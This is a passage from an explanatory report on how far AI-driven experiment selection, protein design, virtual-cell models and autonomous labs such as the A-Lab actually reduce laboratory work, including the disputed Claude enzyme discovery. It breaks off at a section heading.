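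The chemist must also decide how much weight to give uncertainty. If the score had added three standard deviations instead of one, the algorithm would have picked 120°C first. Too little weight can leave a search stuck at the first good result, and too much wastes tests on unpromising options. Many laboratories instead score each option by its expected improvement, the average amount by which it should beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

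### How large are the savings?

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that chooses each experiment from the results so far. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed how many experiments the software saves. They used a ratio called the acceleration factor:

Acceleration factor = tests the baseline needs to reach a target / tests the algorithm needs

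The 33 published figures for the reduction in tests range from 1.3-fold to 100-fold, with a median of sixfold. If the median applied to every laboratory, a search that now takes 60 tests would take ten. But the baselines vary a great deal.

| What the laboratory wanted to improve | Baseline | Where the results came from | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis temperature | Human experts | Computer model | 1.3 |
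| Solubility of a drug | Random choice | Old measurements | 5 |
| Toughness of a structure | The same algorithm without simulation data | New experiments | 10 |
| Toughness of a structure | Evenly spaced grid | New experiments | 18 or 56 |
| Light from quantum dots | Evenly spread tests | New experiments | 37.5 |
| Conductivity and processing temperature of a metal film | Random choice | Model fitted to old measurements | 100 |

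Random choice is a weak baseline, because chemists do not choose experiments at random. Only one figure in the list, 1.3, compares Bayesian optimisation with human experts. The experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature, and the algorithm needed ten. That problem had only one setting to adjust, so people should have done well. Adesiji and colleagues expect the algorithm's advantage to grow with more settings.

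In one contest, fifty expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable features, using results that laboratories had already measured. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser was ahead by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. The chemists' early lead matters in slow fields, where a laboratory may never get beyond its first few experiments.

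The measured saving depends on the target as well as the baseline. The two figures for toughness against a grid, 18 and 56, come from the same study. The lower one uses the grid's best result as the target, and the higher one uses the best result the algorithm found within a time limit.

The figure for quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, is more misleading. Researchers first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over nine settings, then gave the results to the algorithm, which beat their best result in four more experiments. The figure of 37.5 comes from dividing 150 by 4, but the algorithm had learned from those 150 experiments, so the whole campaign took 154. The comparison shows that the algorithm used the data well, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm could have succeeded without them.

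Only seven of the 33 figures come from new physical experiments. Most of the rest come from replaying old measurements, which is a fair way to compare algorithms but leaves out failed experiments and equipment faults. Adesiji and colleagues also note that the figures often leave out the tests researchers ran to set up the laboratory and decide which settings to search.

The saving from adding simulation data is more informative, because the baseline was already a good algorithm. Before the algorithm began, engineers gave it simulated predictions of how the structures would behave under load. It then needed a tenth as many physical tests as the same algorithm without them.

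### An enzyme and a nanocrystal

In 2024 Jacob Rapp, Bennett Bremer and Philip Romero of the University of Wisconsin–Madison described SAMPLE, a system that designs enzymes and tests them with robots. They used it to make a sugar-cutting enzyme more heat-tolerant by combining fragments of known and designed proteins, which could be combined into 1,352 sequences. Four copies of the software ran separately, each starting with six natural enzymes and testing three new designs a round for 20 rounds.

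All four found enzymes that stayed stable at temperatures at least 12°C higher than the starting enzymes did, after testing less than 5% of the possible sequences. This result does not include a comparison with another way of searching, so the researchers estimated the saving by simulating searches with old data on a different family of enzymes. In those simulations, their best selection rules needed 26 tests on average, a third to a quarter as many as random choice.

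Each round took about nine hours of laboratory work, so 20 rounds could have taken a little over a week. They took about six months, including a long pause caused by shipping delays. Better choice of designs reduced the number of tests, but logistics determined when the project finished.

In May 2026, researchers at North Carolina State University published work on PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory that makes nanocrystals from several elements by mixing chemicals in tiny channels. It reportedly ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. That figure measures throughput, but it doesn't show how many experiments the algorithm saved. According to the university, Milad Abolhasani, one of the researchers, has argued that laboratories should test their selection algorithms against a baseline such as random sampling.

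### Proteins designed to work first time

Better prediction could save even more if the first batch of designs already contained one that worked. In protein design, the hit rate is the share of designs that pass a test, usually whether they stick to a chosen target. If each design has an independent chance p of being a hit, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the laboratory therefore needs

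N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

At a hit rate of 0.1%, that means 2,995 tests. At 16%, it means 18.

Those two rates roughly match the improvement that the company Chai Discovery claimed in 2025. It said earlier computer-designed antibodies had a hit rate below 0.1% and reported 16% for its own model, Chai-2. The company tested up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets and went from design to laboratory results in under two weeks.

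Academic designers have reported higher success rates for proteins that are simpler than antibodies. A 2025 paper on a free program called BindCraft reported an average of 46% over 12 targets, with a range of 10% to 100%. These designers chose their own targets and tested their own designs.

People who did not make the software usually report lower success rates. Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company that tests proteins for customers, held a competition in 2024 to design proteins that stick to EGFR, a target of several cancer drugs. In the first round 5 of 201 designs worked, and in the second 53 of 400 did. Some entrants had modified existing antibodies, which is easier than designing a protein from scratch. In 2025 another group collected results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets and found 11.6% worked.

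| Designs | Who reported the result | Hit rate | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier antibody designs | Chai Discovery | Below 0.1% | At least 2,995 |
| EGFR competition, first round | Adaptyv Bio | 2.5% | 119 |
| 15 targets pooled | Independent analysts | 11.6% | 25 |
| EGFR competition, second round | Adaptyv Bio | 13% | 22 |
| Chai-2 antibodies | Chai Discovery | 16% | 18 |
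| BindCraft proteins | The program's designers | 46% | 5 |

These rates can't be ranked against each other, because the targets, types of protein and definitions of a hit all differ. But they suggest that design has improved greatly, even if the independent figures are nearer 10% than 50%.

The last column also wrongly assumes that every target is equally difficult. If each Chai-2 design had had a 16% chance of success, 20 designs would have produced a hit for about 97% of the targets, but they did so for only half. The software must have done much better than 16% on some targets and much worse on others. If a laboratory gets no hits from its first 18 designs, the cause may be a difficult target rather than bad luck, and the next hundred designs may fail too.

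A hit is only a molecule that sticks to its target, so a project that gets its first hit in one round may still need many more rounds to turn it into a drug.

### Fewer tests or fewer rounds?

At McCarty's price of ten cents a base, the DNA for an antibody fragment of 120 amino acids costs $36. Testing 18 fragments instead of 2,995 would cut the cost of DNA from about $108,000 to about $650.

However, the smaller batch may not be faster. Biologists can put thousands of designs into yeast cells, so that each cell displays one on its surface, and then pick out the cells that stick to the target. David Baker's group at the University of Washington tested about 9,000 antibody fragments against each of several targets this way. A laboratory with the right equipment can therefore find a one-in-a-thousand design in a single round. A laboratory that could test only one plate of 96 designs at a time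 would need 32 plates to test 2,995 designs, so a higher hit rate would save it a lot of time.

Choosing experiments one by one can take longer than running random ones in parallel. Suppose a search needs 60 random tests, or ten tests chosen by an algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6, and each test takes 14 days, like the cell culture in the earlier ten-round project. The ten chosen tests take 140 days if each choice depends on the previous result, while the 60 random tests take 14 days if the lab can run them all at once.

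| Plan | Tests | Batches run one after another | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all at once | 60 | 1 | 14 |
| Random, five at a time | 60 | 12 | 168 |
| Chosen, one at a time | 10 | 10 | 140 |
| Chosen, five at a time | 10 | 2 | 28 |

A laboratory that could run 60 tests at once would finish soonest by running them all, although it would spend six times as much as with the algorithm. If it could run only five at once, the algorithm would cut the time by up to a factor of six. The saving would usually be slightly smaller, because the algorithm would have to choose each set of five before seeing any of their results, and so would need a few more tests in total.

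Active learning therefore saves the most time when equipment is scarce or when there are too many options to test at once. It does not save time on a search that already fits into one batch. In other research, each question depends on the last answer. For example, researchers may need to find out which gene matters before they can choose which drug to test. An algorithm can save time in such research only if it makes some of those questions unnecessary.

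Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. If better choices divided the experimental work by 6 and thinking were instant, the ten-round project would go 7.3 times faster. If they divided it by 1.3, as in the comparison with human experts, it would go only 1.6 times faster. The higher figure assumes that the laboratory would otherwise have chosen experiments at random and that every test avoided saves time, so a realistic gain is probably well below it.

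### Why promising designs disappoint

In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026), the chemical engineer Connor Coley argues that chemistry is not short of ideas. Top-scoring molecules designed by AI often underperform when made, and some complex molecules take months or years to make. He calls the distance between designing a molecule and testing it the "execution gap".

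Some disappointment is inevitable because the highest of many imperfect scores is usually partly luck, as in the earlier arithmetic of picking the best of N candidates. The effect gets worse when an algorithm searches far from its training data, where its errors are larger. The chosen molecules may still be better than randomly chosen ones, and Coley doesn't say how often they fall short. His point about making them is harder to answer, since a better score doesn't shorten a difficult synthesis.

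An algorithm could score candidates on how long they take to make as well as on quality. Suppose the most promising molecule would take six months to make, and others almost as promising would take two weeks each. The laboratory could make 13 of the easier molecules in those six months and learn from each result. But this works only if one of them is good enough. Coley says the best autonomous laboratories today are "fenced-in explorers", fast and reliable inside a well-defined search space, and he doubts that they can reach the molecules society most needs.

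Algorithms have even less information to learn from in biology. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, says that AI systems in medicine must learn from "sparse, delayed, and noisy feedback". The paper contrasts this with mathematics, where a program can check answers quickly and cheaply.

The wait for each result limits how often an algorithm can revise its model. It can do so 120 times in 12 hours if results arrive every six minutes, but only 26 times a year if each result takes 14 days. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage of active learning over random choice peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting. With four settings, the lower end of that range is 40 experiments, which would take about a year and a half if each took 14 days and they were run one at a time.

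Noise makes each result less useful. If repeated measurements of the same yield typically differ from their average by two percentage points, a chemist needs about 16 measurements of each option to tell a yield of 80% from one of 78%. An algorithm can choose which measurements to repeat, but it can't avoid repeating some of them.

### An enzyme system in old data

Sometimes the evidence for a discovery is already in a database. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a possible example. The company had asked its language model Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of the model worked for 21 hours.

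*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The copies of Claude found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and chose 20 groups for detailed reports. One copy read the DNA beside an unusual enzyme in some large viruses that infect bacteria, and saw a row of repeats about 200 bases long. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the copy's instructions had not mentioned repeats. Anthropic named the system ART.

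The repeats look like those of CRISPR, but nobody knows what ART does or has shown that it can edit genes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. Some of the evidence that the repeats matter had already been published. In measurements of one virus, short RNAs copied from the repeats made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

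Much of the discovery therefore came from earlier laboratory work. People had collected and sequenced the organisms, and others had organised the proteins into clusters. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* adds that a 2021 paper had already described such an enzyme in one of these viruses and the stretch of non-coding DNA next to it. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and a partner gene.

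Even Claude's role in that result is disputed. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says his team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and shared its unpublished research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he says the two groups found the same genes in the same viruses, though he does not claim to know whether Claude used his work. He objects to calling the result an autonomous discovery because the instructions were narrow and experts had prepared the dataset. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his research, and the company says it did not train the model on users' conversations.

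If Mestre is right about the overlap and Claude did not use his work, two groups found the same pattern independently, which suggests that existing data were enough to reveal it. The AI's main advantage was then speed. Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. If Claude did draw on his unpublished work, the search shows much less about what AI can find by itself. Either way, Claude saved time on analysis, but researchers still have to run the experiments needed to find out what ART does.

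Those experiments may take much longer than the search. In TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR*, the MIT computational biologist Bonnie Berger says that scientists find interesting patterns in sequences fairly often, and that the bottleneck is working out what they do, which was also slow with CRISPR.

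## Can large experimental datasets train models that make later experiments unnecessary?

The search that found the enzyme system ART needed no new experiments, because other scientists had already done them for their own reasons. Several organisations now want to collect data for this kind of use. They would pay once for a large, uniform set of measurements, train a model on it, and then use the model instead of laboratory experiments to answer later questions. Each answer would take seconds rather than weeks, so a project could run many rounds in a day. The strategy has worked for predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is much less certain to work for living cells.

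### The Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists work out these shapes with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, and since 1971 they have put the results in a free public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It began with seven structures and held nearly 200,000 by 2022, the work of more than 60,000 scientists. Burley, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Protein Data Bank*, conservatively estimate that replacing an average structure would cost $100,000, or nearly $20 billion for the whole archive.

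The archive's rules made its data unusually clean, although nobody planned it as training data for AI. Every entry records the positions of atoms in space. According to *Protein Data Bank: the single global archive*, most journals require scientists who publish a new structure to deposit both the structure and the measurements behind it. For structures worked out with X-rays, the archive has required the measurements since 2008, so curators can check them against the structure. Curators also corrected errors in old entries and put everything in a consistent format, as *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* describes.

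AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from these structures and from the sequences of related proteins. In 2020 it predicted many protein shapes nearly as accurately as experiments could measure them. The archive's European curators say in *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* that this would have been impossible without the archive. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* reports more than 214 million predicted structures, over 1,000 for each one scientists had measured by 2022. If one prediction in a thousand replaced a measurement that someone would otherwise have paid for, the savings would cover the $20 billion.

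Even so, experiments have continued. The Protein Data Bank has gained more than 50,000 measured structures since 2022 and now holds over 250,000 (Biester, Zardecki and colleagues, 2026, *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*). Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool report in *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) that biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to speed up their measurements and still check the predictions against new structures.

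Proteins were also a favourable case. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so different laboratories find much the same structure for the same protein. About 10,000 basic folds account for the vast majority of natural proteins. Two hundred thousand structures therefore give an average of 20 examples of each fold, though some folds have far more than others.

### How a perturbation screen works

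Biologists who study cells usually want to know what will happen if they switch off a gene or add a drug. They call such a change a perturbation. One common way to measure many responses at once is Perturb-seq, which works like this:

1. Researchers take cells of one type and give them a disabled form of the CRISPR protein, which blocks genes instead of cutting them.
2. They add a mixture of viruses, each carrying a guide that directs the protein to one gene. They use so few viruses that most of the cells that pick one up get only one.
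3. They wait several days for the activity of the blocked genes to fall.
4. They separate the cells, attach a different barcode to the RNA from each one, and sequence all the RNA together. The sequences show which guide each cell received and how active its other genes are.
5. They average the cells that received the same guide and compare them with cells whose guide targets nothing.

To test drugs, researchers put each one in a separate well and label the cells by well. They then measure how much more or less active each of several thousand genes became. A "virtual cell" is a model meant to predict these changes for drugs or other perturbations that nobody has tested.

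### Atlases of perturbed cells

In 2025 the company Tahoe Therapeutics released Tahoe-100M, a record of how 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines responded to about 1,100 drug treatments. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps growing in the laboratory. The same year, the drug company Xaira released X-Atlas/Orion, a dataset made by blocking nearly every human gene in two cell lines. In January 2026 Tahoe announced a larger drug dataset with two non-profit research organisations, the Arc Institute and Biohub.

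The biggest project is the Billion Cell Atlas, which the sequencing-machine maker Illumina is building with drug companies including AstraZeneca, Merck and Eli Lilly (Illumina, 2026). It is the first part of a plan to measure five billion cells in three years. By July 2026 Illumina had sequenced more than 350 million cells.

| Dataset | Perturbations | Cells | Cells per combination | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
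| Tahoe-100M | 1,100 drug treatments in 50 cell lines | 100 million | About 1,800 | Released in 2025 |
| X-Atlas/Orion | Nearly every gene in 2 cell lines | 8 million | About 200 | Released in 2025 |
| Tahoe, Arc and Biohub | 225,000 pairings of a drug with a patient's cells | Over 120 million | About 530 | Announced in January 2026 |
| Billion Cell Atlas | 20,000 genes in over 200 cell lines | 1 billion | Up to 250 | Over a third sequenced by July 2026 |

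The Arc Institute also runs the Arc Virtual Cell Atlas, a free collection that held data from over half a billion cells by June 2025 (Arc Institute, 2025). It includes Tahoe-100M, but most of the other cells were unperturbed and came from existing public studies.

Few of these projects have published their costs. In April 2026, Biohub committed $500 million over five years and said that an accurate model of the cell would need "orders of magnitude more data" than exists (Biohub, 2026). In October, Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) put the commitments from all its partners at $1.8 billion. That total seems to include more than $500 million that the US government had already spent on datasets, so the new money is probably closer to $1.3 billion.

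### Simple rules that beat the models

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested whether such models can predict the results of new experiments. They compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. Five of the models were foundation models, which are large neural networks that researchers train on data from millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks.

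The first test used an earlier experiment on leukaemia cells, in which researchers had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models could learn from all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. The simple rule just added the two effects together, measuring activity on a logarithmic scale:

Activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

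All seven models made substantially larger errors than this rule, which used no data on pairs at all.

Adding two genes' separate effects cannot predict an interaction, where their combined effect differs from that sum. About 4% of the measurements on gene pairs (5,035 of 124,000) were interactions. The models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicted no change from normal cells. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were seldom right.

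In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of blocking a gene they had never seen blocked. None of them consistently beat a rule that predicted the average result in the training data for every gene.

The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on a perturbation screen in a different cell type. Training on large collections of unperturbed cells helped only a little. This suggests that the foundation models had been trained partly on the wrong kind of data, which is good news for the companies building perturbation atlases.

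The study used only four datasets, all from cell lines that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describe as cancerous, and it didn't exclude perturbations that might have failed to affect their target genes. But other groups have found similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of the drug company Pfizer beat the best deep-learning models with a simple baseline. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

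### Were the tests fair?

A model that predicts the same average response to every perturbation can score well because cells often react to different perturbations in similar ways, for example by growing more slowly. Its predictions will be roughly right for most genes, but they won't help a biologist who wants to know what one particular gene does. *VCBench* (2026) points out that a simple linear model can match the overall trend and still make large errors about which genes a perturbation affects.

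Miller and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, blame the poor results mostly on the way researchers measured accuracy. If a perturbation changes 20 genes out of 1,000, an error averaged over all 1,000 mostly reflects the 980 that stayed the same. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the genes that change, and judging each model against both an uninformative guess and a very good prediction. As Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, explains, the good prediction can come from other cells that received the same perturbation, which is like repeating the experiment. A simple version of such a score is:

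Score = (error of the average − error of the model) / (error of the average − error of a repeat experiment)

Suppose predicting the average is off by 10 units, a repeat experiment is off by 4 because of noise, and the model is off by 7. The model scores 0.5, halfway between guessing the average and repeating the experiment. Miller and colleagues found that deep-learning models beat uninformative guesses on well-calibrated measures. This is reasonable evidence that the models have learned something, but a model needs a score close to 1 to replace an experiment.

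Noisy data may also explain some of the failures. When the differences between perturbations are hard to see, a model can minimise its error by predicting close to the average every time. The screens in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* had roughly 110 to 160 cells for each gene. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cells, so measuring 1,000 cells per gene would reduce the noise to about a third to two-fifths of its level in those screens.

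The question is still disputed. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". The sceptics have support from *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) and from *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, which compared methods on four datasets in July 2026.

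### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute started an annual competition to test models on results that no entrant had seen. For the first one, in 2025, it blocked 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 1,000 cells for each gene. It gave entrants some of the results and asked them to predict the rest. More than 300 teams made a final submission.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. Almost all had a higher average error across all genes than the baseline. The scoring did not penalise this, so the top teams concentrated on the other two measures. One rewarded predictions that matched the correct perturbation more closely than other perturbations, and teams found they could raise their score by exaggerating the predicted effects.

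The winning team, from BioMap Research, found that AI alone did not reliably beat simple statistics, so the team gave its neural network statistics such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. A purely statistical method came third. The models did get better at telling perturbations apart and at identifying which genes changed. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, a blog post by the cell-simulation company Turbine, argues that with relevant data, predictions of certain effects can match laboratory results almost as well as repeat experiments do, but that the challenge was too easy to prove much more.

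The 2026 task was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a task in which entrants had to predict the effects of blocking genes in cell lines for which they had no perturbation results. They received only the cells' normal gene activity and a list of genes. This is closer to what biologists need, because many human cells are rare, won't multiply outside the body, or behave differently in a dish.

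Illumina announced on 19 November 2026 that its Billion Cell Atlas had helped it win a prediction competition against about 1,500 competitors. This is some of the best evidence so far that a huge perturbation atlas is an advantage, but the win shows only that Illumina's predictions were better than the other entries. The announcement gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the predictions came to a repeat experiment. Nor does it compare them with a simple baseline, such as assuming that blocking a gene has the same effect in every cell line. The blog post *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025* (ekernf01, 2025) had recommended that kind of comparison for earlier models. Illumina also used a new algorithm, so the win doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the data. The company sells the machines that produce such data.

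### Two hundred million pairs

Blocking every gene in a cell one at a time takes about 20,000 perturbations. Many diseases and treatments involve several genes, and the number of pairs is 20,000 × 19,999 / 2, or about 200 million. The table shows how many cells a complete screen would need at 250 cells per combination.

| What the screen covers | Combinations | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Every gene in one cell type | 20,000 | 5 million |
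| Every gene in 200 cell types | 4 million | 1 billion |
| Every pair in one cell type | 200 million | 50 billion |
| Every pair in 200 cell types | 40 billion | 10 trillion |
| Every pair in 200 cell types at three times | 120 billion | 30 trillion |

The second row is roughly the size of the Billion Cell Atlas. The last needs about as many cells as there are in a human body, which would cost $300 billion at one cent a cell. Testing each drug at three doses also means testing nine dose combinations for every pair of drugs.

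No laboratory will measure every entry in this table, so a model would have to predict nearly all of them from a small sample. It can do this only if the responses follow regular patterns.

If the effect of changing two genes is usually the sum of their separate effects, as it was in 96% of the measurements on leukaemia cells, then 20,000 single-gene experiments would reveal most of what happens in 200 million pairs. But if 4% of measurements were also exceptions across all pairs, with 1,000 genes measured in each, about eight billion interactions would remain undiscovered. Biologists are often looking for such interactions, as when two drugs kill a cancer only in combination.

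Genes also work in groups. If the 20,000 genes fell into 200 groups, and every gene in a group had the same effect, researchers could predict the effects of all 200 million pairs by testing only 20,100, including one pair within each group. Real groups are much less tidy, but protein structures became predictable partly because many proteins share the same folds.

A third possibility is that results carry over from one cell type to another. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that their best method was more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two cell types they compared. Where a gene's effect differs between cell types, a model has to infer the reason from the cell's normal state, and the cell's RNA may not contain enough information to do so. Turbine calls RNA a "fingerprint" of the cell's internal state, which nobody can observe directly.

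Models also need to separate differences between cells from differences between laboratories. *VCBench* warns that studies differ in their protocols, the genes they measure and the perturbations they use. A single organisation that measured every cell line in the same way would avoid much of this problem, but its results might be specific to its own methods, a risk Crabbe warned about in mouse experiments.

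### Does more data help?

There is little evidence on how scale affects these models, and the effect depends on what researchers increase. In 2024 Alan DenAdel and colleagues trained 375 models on samples from a collection of 22 million mostly unperturbed cells. Performance tended to level off after training on only a fraction of the data. Larger models don't necessarily help either. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues saw no difference between the 4-layer and 33-layer versions of one foundation model.

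Counting cells can also be misleading, because cells that receive the same drug mostly repeat the same information. Adding more of them makes the average less noisy but provides no information about untested drugs. Turbine therefore counts Tahoe-100M as about 55,000 data points, one for each combination of treatment and cell line, instead of 100 million. The dataset planned by Tahoe, Arc and Biohub would have four times as many combinations, with only about 20% more cells.

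The linear model that learned from another cell type did well, which suggests that more perturbation data should help, and Illumina's win is consistent with that. A better test would be to train the same model on 10, 50 and 200 cell lines and compare its accuracy on the same set of unseen cell lines. If the errors kept shrinking at a steady rate, researchers could estimate how much data a model would need to predict results as accurately as a repeat experiment. The Billion Cell Atlas should be large enough for this.

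### What a perfect virtual cell would save

Even the Arc Institute does not expect models to replace every experiment. It imagines researchers trying thousands of perturbations on a computer and then confirming the most promising ones in the laboratory. That would reduce the number of laboratory tests, and perhaps the number of rounds of testing, but each confirmation would take just as long.

A perfect model of a perturbation screen would be no better than the screen itself at predicting what happens in patients. About 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and many of them looked good in cultured cells. A model of the cell could predict patients' responses better than the screen only if it also learned from measurements that track those responses more closely.

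A model could be most useful for cells that researchers can't perturb, such as living neurons in a patient's brain, where even a moderately accurate prediction would be new information. But without perturbing the cells, researchers could not check the prediction directly. They would have to judge it from indirect evidence, such as the model's accuracy in other cell types.

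## What did the autonomous materials laboratory of 2023 discover?

A chemist can test a predicted crystal by trying to make it, whereas a biologist can't easily check a prediction about living neurons. On 29 November 2023, Nature published two papers that seemed to show that both prediction and synthesis could be automated. In one, Google DeepMind predicted hundreds of thousands of stable crystals. In the other, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 "novel" compounds in 17 days. Critics soon argued that none of the 41 was new, and in January 2026 the Berkeley team corrected its paper.

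### Millions of predicted crystals

DeepMind's GNoME is a neural network that estimates a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. It screened candidates, many of them made by swapping elements in known crystals. DeepMind then checked the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation, and retrained the network on the results. About 2.2 million structures looked stable compared with substances already in the databases, and about 380,000 still looked stable when DeepMind also compared them with one another. The company described this as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", according to The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading*.

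The 380,000 crystals were predictions, and making a crystal is slow. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley laboratory, says in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that finding a recipe by hand can take two weeks with luck, and that six months of work may lead nowhere. Even at two weeks each, one chemist would need more than 14,000 years to make them all.

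### How the A-Lab worked

Ceder's team built the A-Lab to speed up this step. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) describes it as a "closed loop" in which software makes the decisions and robots work around the clock. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) explains the process.

1. **Choosing targets.** The team searched the Materials Project, a free database of calculated crystals, for entries missing from the main database of experimental structures. It kept those that DFT placed within 10 meV per atom of the stability limit, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. It dropped compounds that contained rare, toxic or radioactive elements or would react with air.
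2. **Proposing recipes.** Software trained on about 33,000 published procedures looked for known materials similar to the target and suggested up to five sets of starting powders. A second model suggested a temperature.
3. **Mixing and heating.** Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes, dried them, and loaded up to eight samples into each of four furnaces. The samples stayed at their highest temperature for four hours.
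4. **X-ray diffraction.** A robot ground up each product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend largely on which atoms are where.
5. **Interpreting the pattern.** A neural network compared the peaks with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements. Another program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.
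6. **Revising the recipe.** If the target made up no more than half of the sample, an active-learning algorithm worked out which intermediate compounds had formed and tried to avoid the unhelpful ones.

For example, the algorithm found a better route to the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first route went through two compounds that would release only 8 meV per atom by turning into the target, so they had little tendency to react further. The new route went through a different compound, which left 77 meV per atom for the final reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%.

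In 17 days the A-Lab ran 355 experiments, about 21 a day, and reported making 41 of its 58 targets. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41, although only 37% of all the recipes worked. Most of the failures involved slow reactions. The team ground up some of these samples by hand and reheated them, which produced two more targets, for a total of 43. The targets' calculated stability did not clearly predict which ones the laboratory could make.

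### Order and disorder

The critics' main objection depends on the difference between ordered and disordered crystals. In table salt, or sodium chloride, sodium and chlorine atoms alternate in three dimensions, like the squares of a chessboard. Potassium chloride has the same structure, and sodium and potassium can share the metal positions in a single crystal. The crystal is ordered if the two metals follow a fixed repeating pattern, and has compositional disorder if they fill the positions at random. Ordered and disordered crystals can have the same formula but different properties, such as magnetism.

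A standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom in every position, so it cannot represent a position that is half sodium and half potassium. The Materials Project therefore lists only ordered crystals. If chemists have made only the disordered version of a compound, the ordered version can look like an undiscovered material.

The furnace also favours disorder, whereas the DFT energies are for absolute zero. For two kinds of atom in equal numbers, the advantage of a random arrangement is roughly

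Advantage of disorder = kT × ln 2

for each atom in the shared positions, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C this is about 76 meV. An ordered arrangement must have an energy at least that much lower than the random one, or the atoms will tend to mix.

X-rays can sometimes tell the two versions apart. An ordered pattern of metals usually takes longer to repeat, which adds peaks. But X-rays scatter from electrons, so the extra peaks are faint if the two kinds of atom have similar numbers of them. In a simple crystal,

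Strength of extra peaks ∝ (difference in number of electrons)²

Here are three of the A-Lab's targets, with the electrons counted after the metals have given some up to oxygen.

| Target | Metals that might mix | Electrons | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | Magnesium and nickel | 10 and 26 | 256 |
| Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ | Chromium and iron | 21 and 23 | 4 |
| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | Tin and antimony | 46 and 46 | 0 |

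X-rays should easily show whether the metals in the magnesium–nickel compound are ordered. For the tin–antimony compound, the ordered and disordered structures produce almost identical X-ray patterns, and only very weak peaks from small shifts in the atoms' positions could distinguish them.

### What the critics found

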